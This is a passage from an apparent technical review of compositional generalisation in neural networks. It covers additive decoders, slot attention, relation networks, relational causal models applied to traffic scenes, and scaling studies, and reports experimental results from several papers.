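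Even when outcomes add up, showing every primitive in training isn't enough. A customer who saw only the red cube and the blue sphere would have seen both colours and both shapes, but could work out only that a blue cube and a red sphere cost £15 together. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a general condition for when a new combination can be predicted. It represents each combination as a list of ones and zeros that records which properties the combination has. The new combination's list must be a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1. If the customer had also seen the red sphere, the blue cube would meet this condition, with weights of 1 for the red cube, 1 for the blue sphere and −1 for the red sphere. The condition also covers waterbirds on land if the model has seen waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds.

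This increases the number of scenes needed to generalise to the 500 descriptions that ten kinds of road object and five relations can form. Ten scenes can show every element, but an additive rule has 23 independent quantities: a baseline, nine differences between the first objects, four between the relations and nine between the second objects. Determining the rule therefore takes at least 23 scenes. That is still far fewer than 500, but "A tows B" is hardly a sum of separate contributions from A, "tows" and B.

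### Proofs about pictures of several objects

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a similar result for much more complicated outcomes, such as whole pictures. They assume that the world produces its data in two steps. A component function φₖ first turns the description zₖ of each component into a partial result, and a composition function C then combines the partial results:

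f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

In their main example, a program draws two simple shapes, called sprites, on separate canvases and lays one canvas over the other. They prove that a model that fits the training data perfectly will also be right about every new combination, under these conditions:

- The model combines its parts with the same function C as the world does.
- Training shows every value that each component will take in use, though not every combination of values.
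- Training varies enough to reveal each component in full. If the front sprite always covers one corner of the back sprite, no model can learn what that corner looks like.
- The functions are smooth, and the model's components match the true ones in at least one training case.

The proof is easiest when C is a plain sum. If we move one sprite slightly, the change in the picture doesn't depend on the other sprite, so we can learn from training how the picture responds to a small change in each sprite, for every value the sprite can take. Adding up these small changes gives the component function, apart from a constant that the matching case supplies.

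To test the theorem, Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 pictures in which one sprite had a standard form while the other varied. The networks received the true position, shape, size and colour of both sprites and had to draw the picture. A score of 1 meant a perfect drawing, and 0 meant one no better than always drawing the average picture. An all-purpose network scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of combination but −0.50 over all combinations. A network with a separate part for each sprite and a built-in rule for overlaying them scored 0.96 on familiar kinds and 0.95 over all combinations.

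The second network did worse when the researchers broke the conditions. If training left out a range of positions, it made errors at exactly those positions. If the two sprites were always so close that one hid part of the other, its score over all combinations fell to 0.59. But a version that allowed transparent sprites scored 0.98 even though it could not meet the third condition. The conditions therefore guarantee success, but a model can also succeed without them. They are also hard to check outside a toy world. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) builds on this theory but offers no guarantee for its own method, because it is hard to show that the real data-generating process meets the third condition.

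These networks turned descriptions into pictures, whereas a car's software has to turn pictures into descriptions. Lachapelle and colleagues studied autoencoders, which do both. An encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from them, so training needs no labels. They prove that if the decoder draws a separate picture for each object, adds these pictures together, and rebuilds the training pictures perfectly, then the numbers will separate the objects and the decoder will also draw new combinations correctly. The proof requires some technical conditions, including that the training cases form one connected region.

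Lachapelle and colleagues tested an additive decoder on pictures of two balls at various heights, leaving out of training every picture with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw the missing pictures, but an ordinary decoder could not. They warn that some combinations an additive decoder can produce may not be reasonable. For example, nothing in the addition prevents two solid balls from occupying the same place.

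Even if a decoder draws new combinations of objects correctly, the encoder may not recognise them. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by also training the encoder on pictures the decoder draws. The encoder first describes two training pictures as sets of slots. The system then mixes slots from the two sets, draws a new picture from the mixture and encodes that picture. Training penalises the encoder if the resulting slots differ from the ones used to draw the picture. With this penalty and an additive decoder, the encoder provably separates the objects in every new combination. The proof assumes that each pixel depends on only one object at a time and that training has shown every state of each object.

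Wiedemer and colleagues tried these changes on Slot Attention, a popular slot-based model, using pictures of two sprites that never overlapped. They measured how well the slots predicted the sprites' true properties, with 1 as a perfect score. The standard model scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on new ones. Making the decoder additive raised the score on new combinations only to 0.83, adding the practice raised it to 0.92, and removing a random step from the encoder raised it to 0.94. Dividing a scene into slots therefore did not guarantee compositional generalisation, even for pictures this simple.

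*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a network must encode a picture as a sum of parts, one for each property and all at right angles to each other, if it is to give stable answers whichever suitable set of combinations it trained on. Current vision and vision-language models only partly have this structure, and those that come closer to it tend to do better on unseen combinations.

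The additive proofs assume that objects don't affect each other, which is their main weakness. An additive decoder can't handle even one object hiding another. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) extends the theory to functions that allow interactions up to a fixed level of complexity. But in Phoenix, the difficulty came entirely from the interaction between objects.

### Reusing a mechanism

A system can still predict a new arrangement whose parts interact if the same interaction appeared elsewhere in its training data. *Learning by Analogy*, a 2025 paper, treats a picture as the product of many small modules, each of which takes a few inputs. A model trained without any pictures of a peacock eating rice may have learned the relevant module from a picture of a chicken eating rice. In general, a new combination is predictable if each module received the inputs it will now receive at some point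 in training, even if different modules received theirs in different examples.

New arrangements are easier to predict when modules have few inputs, because training has fewer combinations to cover. Suppose the path of a towed vehicle depended on ten kinds of truck, ten kinds of load and three road surfaces. Training would have to cover 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 cases. If the path depended only on the surface and on whether the connection was rigid, 3 × 2 = 6 cases would be enough.

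But practising each module alone may not be enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies how language models combine reasoning skills, and notes that a new problem can connect familiar modules at points where they were never connected before. When the researchers withheld some basic skills from training, adding examples of those skills alone didn't restore performance on multi-step problems. The models also needed examples that combined the skills.

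### One set of rules for every scene

The proofs about pictures fix the number of objects in advance, but a real junction may have one car or twelve. In *Relational Structural Causal Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ejaz and Bareinboim ask what can carry over from one scene to another when both the objects and their relations change.

Ejaz and Bareinboim start from structural causal models, a standard tool for reasoning about causes. Such a model has a list of variables, normally fixed, and a mechanism for each one, which is a function that computes the variable from its causes and some unobserved noise. Ejaz and Bareinboim instead list types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the attributes of each type. All objects of a type share one mechanism for each attribute.

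The running example has three types of object: signals, pedestrians and cars. A signal can control a pedestrian or a car, and a pedestrian can be in a car's path. Each signal shows "walk" or "drive", each pedestrian crosses or waits, and each car brakes or goes. The rule for cars is to brake if any signal that controls the car shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing. Noise, such as an inattentive driver, reverses the outcome 20% of the time. The model can apply the shared rules to any number of objects and relations, given a list of those in the scene.

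It might seem that a shared rule would solve the problem, since a system could learn it in one scene and use it in the next. But the system has to learn the rule from data, and different rules can produce the same data. Ejaz and Bareinboim compare the rule above with one that differs in a single word. Under the "or" rule, the signals tell a car to stop if at least one of them shows "walk". Under the "exclusive or" rule, they do so only if an odd number of them show "walk". If no pedestrian is crossing, the chances that the car brakes are:

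| Controlling signals that show "walk" | "Or" rule | "Exclusive or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In scene A, the first training scene, no car obeys more than one signal. The two rules therefore produce identical data, and more recordings of the scene would not help to choose between them. In scene C, a new scene, one car obeys two signals. When both signals show "walk", the car brakes 80% of the time under one rule and 20% under the other.

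The impossibility theorem generalises this example. For any collection of training scenes and any target scene with a different arrangement of objects and relations, every relational model has an alternative that gives the same probabilities in all the training scenes but different ones in the target scene. In the proof, the second model adds a condition that is true only in the target arrangement. For instance, cars might follow the usual rule except in scenes with exactly two signals, three pedestrians and three cars in a certain layout, where they brake at random.

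Real traffic is very unlikely to follow such a rule, so the theorem doesn't show that learning systems will fail in new scenes. But the data alone don't exclude the rule, just as training pictures don't exclude the function that answers "stonefly" for every other picture. Assuming that all cars share one mechanism doesn't exclude it either. Ejaz and Bareinboim accept that relational networks can generalise in practice, but say that this success must come from further assumptions, such as a preference for smooth or simple rules. The "exclusive or" rule is harder to exclude this way than the contrived one, because "or" and "exclusive or" are about equally simple to write down.

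### Watching and intervening

A car's software often has to predict what would happen if someone took a particular action, which is harder to learn than what usually happens. Suppose a scene has one signal, one pedestrian and one car, and the driver looks only at the signal. The signal shows "walk" 30% of the time. The pedestrian crosses 60% of the time on "walk" and 40% on "drive", while the car brakes 80% of the time on "walk" and 20% on "drive".

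An observer would see the car brake 43% of the times the pedestrian crosses and 33% of the times the pedestrian waits. The pedestrian seems to influence the car, but both are only responding to the signal. If a police officer made the pedestrian cross every time, the car would brake on 38% of occasions, the same as if the pedestrian always waited:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

This calculation treats each state of the signal separately and weights it by how common it is. It is valid only if we know that the signal is the only common cause. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, without such knowledge, observing a scene doesn't in general determine the effect of an intervention in that same scene. Their proof applies whenever some type of object or relation has at least two attributes.

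### What makes prediction possible

The missing knowledge can come from a causal graph, which records what can directly affect what and under which relation. In the traffic example, a signal can affect a car only if it controls that car, and a pedestrian can affect a car only if the pedestrian is in the car's path. This excludes the contrived rule, because a car's braking can't depend on the layout of the whole scene.

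With the graph, a prediction can carry over from one object to another if the training data include an object of the same type whose influences took all the values that the new object's influences can take, and if no hidden common causes affect the attribute being predicted. For example, one car in scene C obeys one signal and has two pedestrians in its path, as does a car in scene A. The scene A car's chance of braking in each situation therefore applies directly to the scene C car, even if the rest of the scene is completely different.

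The car with two signals still fails the test, since scene A has no such car. But it passes if we also know how the signals' influences combine. Suppose we know that a driver responds only to whether at least one controlling signal shows "walk". Two signals have four possible states, but for this driver they reduce to "yes" and "no", and we have seen both cases in cars with one signal. If we knew instead that the influences combine by "exclusive or", the same data would give a different definite answer when both signals show "walk".

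A system can predict more if it assumes more, but the extra predictions are only as reliable as the assumption. Ejaz and Bareinboim tested this by giving their learning system the wrong rule for combining influences. When the true rule depended on how many related objects were in each state and the system looked only at the majority, its accuracy fell substantially. When the true rule depended on the majority and the system used the counts, accuracy fell only slightly, because the majority can be worked out from the counts. When designers are unsure, it is safer to keep more detail, though the system will then need training examples of more situations.

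### The traffic experiment

Ejaz and Bareinboim built the theory into relational neural causal models, which have one small neural network for each attribute and reuse it for every object of that type. The causal graph determines which inputs each network receives. In the main experiment, they trained models on one of three simulated scenes (A, B or C) or on A and B together, with 10,000 samples from each training scene. The models then had to estimate how likely each of the three cars in scene C would be to brake if someone made all the pedestrians in its path cross.

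The experiment made the task harder by not giving the models the rule for how influences combine. It compared the relational model with four others trained on the same data. Two were causal models that split each scene into triples of one signal, one pedestrian and one car. One used every possible triple, and the other used only triples whose members were related. The other two were ordinary networks that predicted braking from the numbers and states of the related signals and pedestrians, without modelling causes. One based its estimates only on cars with the same number of related objects as the target car. As a gold standard, the researchers also trained a separate causal model directly on scene C with the correct graph.

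| Training data | Car in scene C | Its surroundings compared with training | Relational model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | Car 2 | The same | Accurate |
| Scene B | Car 2 | Smaller | Accurate |
| Scene A | Car 1 | Larger, with a second signal | Inaccurate |
| Scenes A and B | Car 1 | Covered by the two scenes together | Accurate |

Where the data were sufficient to determine the answer, according to the theory, the relational model's squared error was often about 100 times smaller than that of the four rivals, and it often matched the gold standard. For car 2, the relational model trained on scene A gave better estimates than the two triple-based models trained on scene C itself. The ordinary network that matched cars by their surroundings did well on car 3, where no common cause distorted the observed frequencies.

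Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that no method could have been sure of the answer for car 1 from the same data and graph, so the failure was not a fault in the network. They describe a second rule that changes nothing in scene A but reverses a car's response whenever two of its signals show "walk". In scene C, each signal shows "walk" 30% of the time, so both do so 9% of the time. If both pedestrians have to cross, car 1 brakes 80% of the time under the original rule and 74.6% under the second (0.91 × 80% + 0.09 × 20%).

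Ejaz and Bareinboim's method checks whether the training data determine the answer to a question. It trains the model twice, requiring it to fit the data each time, but pushes the answer as low as possible in one run and as high as possible in the other. If the two runs agree, the data determine the answer. If they don't, the method reports failure. In a test that moved from two cars to three, it correctly identified which of two questions could be answered from the data. That question was easy, though, because the causal graph already implied that the first car's attribute had no effect on the other's.

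In a further experiment, the researchers trained on scenes with up to 50 objects and tested on scenes with up to 75. Accuracy stayed stable, and each object still had about as many related objects as in training. Accuracy depends on whether an object's immediate surroundings are familiar, not on the size of the scene.

### What the model takes for granted

Each "traffic scene" is a short list of yes-or-no values rather than a camera image. The researchers generated these values from randomly chosen mechanisms that fit the causal graph. They gave the model this graph, the types of object and the relations in each scene. The model therefore doesn't have to pick out the objects or recognise how they are related, which is a large part of what reasoning about a scene requires.

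Ejaz and Bareinboim say the graph can come from experts or other learning methods, and they tested what happens when it is wrong. Removing the influence of signals on cars from the graph made the estimates much worse, but removing their influence on pedestrians made little difference. Letting every signal and pedestrian affect every car also made the estimates worse, though less so than the first error. Even with a wrong graph, the relational model did at least as well as the triple-based models did with the right one. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only one question about one car.

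The choice of types matters at least as much. Suppose a system has seen many towed trailers but never a towed pickup. If "trailer" and "pickup" are separate types, each has its own mechanism for motion, and nothing the system learned about trailers carries over. If both belong to the type "vehicle", the towing rule applies to the pickup too, but the system will predict that pickups respond to towing as trailers do. That prediction would be wrong for a pickup with its front wheels turned, like the one in Phoenix, unless wheel angle were one of the attributes. An object that fits none of the types has no mechanism, so the theory can't predict anything about it until someone assigns it to a type or adds a new one.

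## Do networks built around objects and relations generalise better?

A network that starts from a picture has to find the objects and relations for itself, unlike Ejaz and Bareinboim's traffic model. Some researchers try to make this easier by building objects, or relations between pairs of objects, into the network's design. In several tests, such designs handle new combinations of familiar properties better than ordinary networks, mostly when training data or computing power is limited. There is much less evidence that they help with new kinds of object.

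### How slot attention divides a picture

Locatello and colleagues introduced a popular design of this sort in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An ordinary vision network first turns the picture into feature vectors, roughly one for each small patch. Slot attention then sorts the patches into K slots:

1. Give each slot random starting values, drawn from the same distribution for every slot.
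2. Score how well each patch matches each slot, and divide the patch among the slots according to the scores.
3. For each slot, average the features of all the patches, weighting each patch by the slot's share of it.
4. Use a small network, the same one for every slot, to combine this average with the slot's previous values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.

Step 2 applies the softmax to each patch's scores, so a patch's shares add up to 1. One slot can gain part of a patch only if another loses it, which is why researchers say that the slots compete. As a result, the slots can't all represent the most striking object and leave out the rest of the picture.

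Suppose half the patches show a red car and half show a white van. Two numbers describe each patch, its redness and its whiteness, so the car's patches are (2, 0) and the van's are (0, 2). The two slots happen to start at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If we measure the match by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results, a red patch scores 2 with the first slot and 1 with the second. The softmax then gives the first slot 73% of each red patch and, by symmetry, 27% of each white one. The first slot's average is:

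0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (1.46, 0.54)

If this average replaces the slot's old values, the slot's share of the red patches rises to 86% in the second round and 95% in the third. The small initial difference grows until one slot describes the car and the other the van. The real method also learns how to compare patches with slots and how to update the slots, but *When Slots Compete* (2026) likewise describes it as a learned version of soft k-means, a standard way to sort data into clusters around moving centres.

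Slot attention can train without labels as part of an autoencoder, which reconstructs the image from the slots. Each slot can hold only limited information, and the parts of an object help to predict one another, so a slot can probably summarise one whole car more easily than half a car and half a van. But the training loss measures only how well the autoencoder reconstructs the image, so a slot may still represent a car together with its shadow, or a piece of the background.

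No slot is reserved for a particular type of object, such as cars or pedestrians. The slots all start from the same distribution, so engineers can use more of them after training than during it. The design therefore suits scenes with varying numbers of objects. It also helps with binding by keeping each object's properties in one vector, but it doesn't record how the objects are related.

### One function for every pair

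A relation network applies a single learned function g to every pair of objects, adds up the results, and uses a second function f to turn the sum into an answer:

answer = f(sum over all pairs i, j of g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

Suppose g gives 1 if the first vehicle tows the second and 0 otherwise. Three vehicles form six ordered pairs, and the sum of g over these pairs is the number of vehicles being towed. A fourth vehicle adds six more pairs, but the network has no new weights to learn. If g responds to the tow bar, it should also work for two vehicles that never appeared together in training.

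The sum shows that one vehicle is under tow without showing which. Graph networks keep this information by adding up the results for each object separately and using them to update that object's vector:

new oⱼ = h(oⱼ, sum over i of g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

Several rounds of updates can pass information along a chain. If a truck tows a car and the car tows a trailer, the first round can carry the truck's speed to the car and the second can carry it on to the trailer.

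Both designs need some unit to treat as an object. The first relation networks for images used the feature vector at each grid position, so one "object" could contain half an item, two items or only background.

### Learning "same" and "different"

Deciding whether two items are identical is a simple test of relational reasoning. Primates, birds, rodents and even insects can learn to do it, according to studies cited in *SpatialSim*. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks on two tasks that used the same pictures of small black-and-white patterns on a blank background. The networks quickly learned to tell whether the patterns were side by side or one above the other. But when the task was to tell whether the patterns were identical, more than half of the training runs never did better than guessing once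 the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million examples.

The networks had trouble with wider pictures, which allow more arrangements, but not with larger patterns, which also add variety. Ricci and colleagues therefore suspect that the networks learned a separate template for comparing each pair of positions instead of a general rule.

The same three researchers then tried a relation network, using items with two shapes and six colours. They left one of the 12 combinations out of training, such as the cyan square, but kept others that shared its colour or shape, such as cyan circles and green squares. The network reached about 90% on its training pictures but did no better than guessing on pictures with the missing item. The function it applies to every pair had apparently overfitted to the training items. A shared function can still learn a list of facts, such as "two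 green squares are the same".

The researchers had more success when they cut the picture up by hand and gave each item to its own copy of the same convolutional network. A final classifier compared the two outputs and learned "same or different" easily at every picture size. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in separating the objects. However, the experiment measured how quickly the network learned, not whether it could compare items it had never seen.

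*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that other researchers have cited these results as evidence for the broader claim that feed-forward networks can't learn the relation at all. Later evidence is mixed. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a study by Puebla and Bowers in which networks did well on pictures similar to their training data but much worse when the same relation appeared in very different pictures. The paper itself argues that ordinary convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which means practising on many related tasks. If so, a special design is not the only way to get a network to learn the relation.

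### Giving one object an unfamiliar look

A slot model could still be useful for unforeseen objects if it kept them separate from everything else. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, using four object-centric models, including slot attention, and five collections of computer-generated pictures. After training, they changed one object in each test picture by shifting its colour or giving it a texture from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In one collection, they added a triangle, a shape absent from the training pictures. These were new elements, unlike the missing combinations in the relation network's test.

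The models usually still separated the objects, although in some cases the new texture made them somewhat worse at it. Dittadi and colleagues also trained small networks to read each object's properties from the slots. These networks' accuracy barely changed for the unaltered objects but often fell sharply for the altered one.

The readers made errors about the object's unchanged properties, since they didn't have to name the new colour, texture or shape. For example, an odd colour could make a cube's shape or size harder to identify. Retraining the readers on the altered pictures helped little, so the slots had probably lost some of the information. On a road, a model like this might notice an unfamiliar vehicle and still describe the car beside it correctly, but its description of the unfamiliar one would be unreliable.

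Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the picture with a grey square or adding more objects did little harm to the separation, but cropping and enlarging the picture often harmed it a lot. Property readings often became less accurate.

Dittadi and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, which encode the whole picture in one vector, but the comparison was inconclusive because these networks often did little better than a fixed guess even before the changes. The study therefore shows how slots behave when one object is strange, but not whether they generalise better than a single vector.

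### Three worlds with missing combinations

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, made a more careful comparison using three synthetic worlds. Each object in CLEVRTex has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, giving 192 combinations, such as a small, rusty metal teapot. Super-CLEVR contains vehicles that vary in five properties, and MOVi-C contains household objects that vary in kind and size.

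In each world, the researchers kept 20% of the combinations of object properties for the test and made three training sets from the rest. In CLEVRTex, the easy set included 80% of all combinations (about 154), the medium set 40% (77) and the hard set 20% (38). MOVi-C used the same percentages, but Super-CLEVR was too easy with them, so its sets had 10%, 5% and 1%. Every set had 40,000 training pictures, with about 42 questions per picture, so only the variety of objects differed. The test used new combinations of properties, but each property had appeared in training, so it didn't include new kinds of object.

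The dense encodings came from DINOv2, a large vision network that represents a picture with 256 vectors, one for each patch. The object-centric encodings came from DINOSAURv2, which condenses those 256 vectors into seven slots, one each for the background and up to six objects. A second network, with two or five layers, then learned to answer the questions from one of the encodings. The table gives its accuracy on the held-out CLEVRTex combinations.

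| Answering network | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Dense encoding | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Small | Slots | 76.5% | 71.2% | 55.6% |
| Small | True properties | 94.6% | 89.0% | 70.2% |
| Larger | Dense encoding | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Larger | Slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Larger | True properties | 99.2% | 97.5% | 76.2% |

A network that saw only the questions, and no picture, got about 42%.

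With the small answering network, slots did better than the dense encoding on eight of the nine training sets. The largest gain, 12.3 points, was on the medium CLEVRTex set. In the other two worlds, no gain exceeded 1.6 points. With the larger answering network, the dense encoding led on all three easy sets, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. On the hard sets, slots led by at most 0.4 points, practically a tie. A second pair of encodings, built on the vision network SigLIP2, showed a similar pattern.

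Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in harder settings, but their results support this mainly for small answering networks. Slots also needed less computation, since each training step of the answering network takes about four times as much with the dense encoding's 256 vectors as with seven slots. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the dense encoding needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots, and three times as much to finish 3.5 points ahead. Slots also did better when there were fewer training pictures. With the larger network, the dense encoding overtook them in MOVi-C only on the more varied sets and with all 40,000 pictures.

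Having fewer vectors doesn't fully explain the slots' advantage. When Kapl and colleagues compressed the dense encoding to seven vectors by other methods, it did worse than the slots. It is harder to rule out that extra training may explain some of the lead. They trained the slot model on pictures from each synthetic world before testing it, whereas the dense encodings came straight from a general-purpose network. On the other hand, the default of seven slots put the slot model at a disadvantage. With 11 slots, its accuracy on the easy CLEVRTex set rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, level with the dense encoding.

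### Perfect perception and wrong answers

The most informative results are in the "true properties" rows, where the researchers bypassed the vision system and gave the answering network a correct description of every visible object. After training on the hard CLEVRTex set, the larger network correctly answered 99.6% of questions about familiar combinations but only 76.2% about new ones. Its scores on new combinations were 67.0% in Super-CLEVR and 78.8% in MOVi-C.

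The network received each object separately, with its correct properties, so these errors must come from how it used the descriptions, not from poor vision. Suppose all the teapots in the training pictures are made of rusty metal or blue denim. A network can then learn to count teapots partly by their material without increasing its training loss, and miscount when a teapot is made of sandstone. A short program that checked only each object's shape would always count correctly.

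Even perfect slots would have removed less than half of the errors on the hard CLEVRTex set, where the larger network answered 44.5% of questions wrongly with slots and 23.8% wrongly with the true properties. A different answering network might make better use of the same descriptions, but making this one deeper is unlikely to be enough. Versions with 10 or 15 layers did no better than the five-layer one when they worked from slots or dense encodings.

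More variety in training did help. The same network, given the true properties, reached 99.2% when it was trained on 154 combinations instead of 38. Variety also mattered more than the number of pictures. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 pictures from the more varied easy set as with 40,000 from the medium set.

### Keeping properties apart

If a network confuses shape with material, engineers can try to separate the parts that process each property. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) developed such a design in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, after training more than 5,000 vision models to name the properties shown in pictures.

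They also varied how new the test combinations were. For a mild test, the training data might leave out small blue cubes but include small blue spheres, small red cubes and large blue cubes. For a strict one, it would leave out every small blue object, every small cube and every blue cube, so that no pair of those properties appears in training. On two of the six collections, most models scored close to 100% in milder tests but struggled in the strict one. When the test included a property value that was absent from training, such as a new colour, no model generalised properly on any collection. This is unsurprising for a classifier, because training never rewards it for predicting a label that never occurs.

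An attribute-invariant network has a separate first layer for each property, a large shared middle section, and a separate output for each property. If the network gets an object's colour wrong, training adjusts the colour layer and the shared section but not the shape layer, so the shape layer isn't directly trained to pick up cues about colour. Camposampiero and colleagues say this encourages the properties to stay independent but doesn't guarantee it.

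On the strict test, where an answer counts as correct only if every property is right, attribute-invariant networks beat an ordinary network of the same type by an average of 23.43 percentage points. The gain varied widely. Accuracy rose from 11.3% to 66.2% on a collection of puzzle figures, but only from 33.9% to 43.9% on pictures of cars. A completely separate network for each property usually did even better, but it increased the number of parameters by 300 to 600%, compared with 6 to 16% for the attribute-invariant design.

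This approach needs labels for every property during training. It also separates properties rather than objects, so it complements slots. All of its gains were on new combinations.

### Joining slots to rules

A designer can also replace the learned answering network with explicit rules. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) does this with DeepObjectLog, a system that estimates how likely each slot is to contain a real object and how likely that object is to belong to each class. A logic program then calculates the probability of each possible answer.

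In the main test, the system sees a picture of up to three handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Training provides the correct sum but not the digits, their positions or how many there are. Suppose one slot is 80% likely to contain a 3 and 20% likely to contain an 8, while another is 90% likely to contain a 4 and 10% likely to contain a 9. The probability of a sum of 12 is:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

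The first term is for 3 and 9, and the second is for 8 and 4. If the correct sum is 12, training changes the network to make both pairs more likely. The sum alone can't show which pair is right, but other pictures containing the same digits can.

Colamonaco and colleagues trained on 75% of the digit combinations and tested on the rest. DeepObjectLog got 90.0% of the new sums right. Slot attention with an ordinary classifier got 98.9% on familiar combinations but 13.3% on new ones, and the best of the other systems trained on this task got 52.3% on new ones. These other systems had to learn addition from examples, whereas DeepObjectLog had the rule from the start. But a system with the same rule and no slots got only 35.8%, so the rule alone wasn't enough either.

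DeepObjectLog also handled more digits than it had trained on, though less well, scoring 69.7% with four digits and 44.1% with five. In a card game, after the researchers added a rule for a new type of poker hand without retraining the vision system, DeepObjectLog identified such hands with an average accuracy of 72%, though this varied a great deal between training runs. The combinations, the number of objects and some of the rules were new in these tests, but the digits and playing cards were all of familiar kinds.

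The system sometimes gave the right sum after misidentifying the digits. On new combinations, its accuracy at identifying digits was only 65%. These errors matter if engineers want to reuse what it has learned with other rules. A system that mistakes 3 and 4 for 2 and 5 still gets the right sum, but it would give the wrong answer if asked for the largest digit.

### Finding and describing objects in photographs

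Most of these experiments used simple computer-generated pictures. Kapl and colleagues cite earlier work in which slot methods that did well on simple scenes did much worse on complex textures or real photographs. A patterned shirt contains many sharp edges that don't separate objects, while a grey car may have almost no visible edge against a grey road.

One remedy is to have the slots reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the picture's pixels, as DINOSAURv2 does. The slots then don't have to capture every visual detail, such as each stripe on a shirt. DeepObjectLog used an earlier model of this type on natural photographs, but was only about as accurate on the final task as the methods it was compared with. Its advantage was that it identified some of the objects without any labels for them.

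Slots may not need to discover objects, because segmentation models, such as the one SAFe uses on road scenes, can outline them and another network can then encode each outlined object separately. Rubinstein and colleagues asked in 2025 whether this meant object-centric learning was finished. They and others want researchers to judge object-centric encodings more by how useful they are for later tasks than by how well they outline objects.

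The argument is strong when applied to finding objects. A model that has learned from a huge variety of photographs has a clear advantage over one that must discover objects by rebuilding a few thousand synthetic scenes. The experiment in which researchers cut up pictures by hand also suggests that good outlines could make some relations much easier to learn. But SAFe still had trouble separating unfamiliar objects from one another, and errors remained when Kapl and colleagues supplied the true properties, which shows that perfect outlines wouldn't be enough.

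A system also has to describe what it has outlined. In *Divide and Conquer*, Chen and Zhao (2023) tried to do this for kinds of object absent from training. Their method learns 1,000 prototypes, vectors that stand for recurring features such as a round shape, stripes or wheels. It describes each region of a photograph by how well the region matches each prototype. A honey jar that never appeared in training might match "round" and "container". A second network then answers questions in steps, such as finding the jar and then finding what is behind it.

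Chen and Zhao took two collections of questions about photographs, chose ten kinds of object at random, and removed every training picture and question that contained any of them. Prototypes raised accuracy on questions about these objects from 52.8% to 54.8% in one collection and from 57.5% to 59.7% in the other. They also raised accuracy from 57.5% to 60.7% in a third collection, which left the new objects out of the training questions but not necessarily the pictures.

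These are among the few results here that concern new kinds of object, and the gains are small. Prototypes also improved answers about familiar objects, by 1.8 points in the first collection and 1.2 in the second, so only part of the benefit was specific to new objects. In the first collection, the gap between familiar and new objects shrank only from 9.2 to 9.0 points.

The objects weren't entirely new to the system either. Its visual features came from a pretrained object detector and its word vectors from a model trained on text, so both could contain information about objects left out of the question-answering data. One of the "unseen" kinds was "woman", which the system matched to the men in its training pictures because of their similar clothing.

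## Do larger models and more varied data close the gap?

Pretraining on other photographs made Chen and Zhao's results harder to interpret, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to train one general model on so much varied data that few objects remain unforeseen. A Onewheel is new to a network trained only on cars, trucks and bicycles, but probably not to one trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web.

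Even a large, varied dataset can't contain every arrangement of every object. The case for scale therefore also depends on the bolder claim that a large enough network, trained on enough combinations, will learn to combine familiar elements correctly without slots, built-in relations or explicit rules.

### Ordinary networks that learn to compose

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this claim on multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They built a large family of tasks from a small set of number grids, defining each task as a weighted sum of at most three grids. The perceptron received an input and a description of the task, and had to calculate the correct output.

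There are 560 ways to choose three parts from 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32. Doubling the parts therefore multiplies the combinations by almost nine, so a network that memorised each one would soon exceed its capacity. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a perceptron can approximate all the tasks, to any chosen accuracy, using a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of parts. The proof does not establish that training will find such a network.

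In their experiments, networks did better on combinations left out of training as the number of training tasks grew, and the number of tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough tasks, larger networks also did better, although they had more room to memorise. With 16 parts, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the missing combinations, where 1 is perfect. This held for six ways of describing the task, including words and worked examples.

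Redhardt and colleagues also found that the training tasks have to cover the possibilities well enough. The network can't learn a part that never appears. The tasks also can't keep one group of parts separate from the rest. For example, a network that has seen trucks tow only trailers and tractors tow only ploughs may not learn how a truck would tow a plough.

This is good evidence against the view that networks need a special design to compose. It is weaker evidence about road scenes, because the perceptrons didn't have to find objects in a picture and the researchers could make sure the training tasks met the conditions.

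### More pictures or more combinations?

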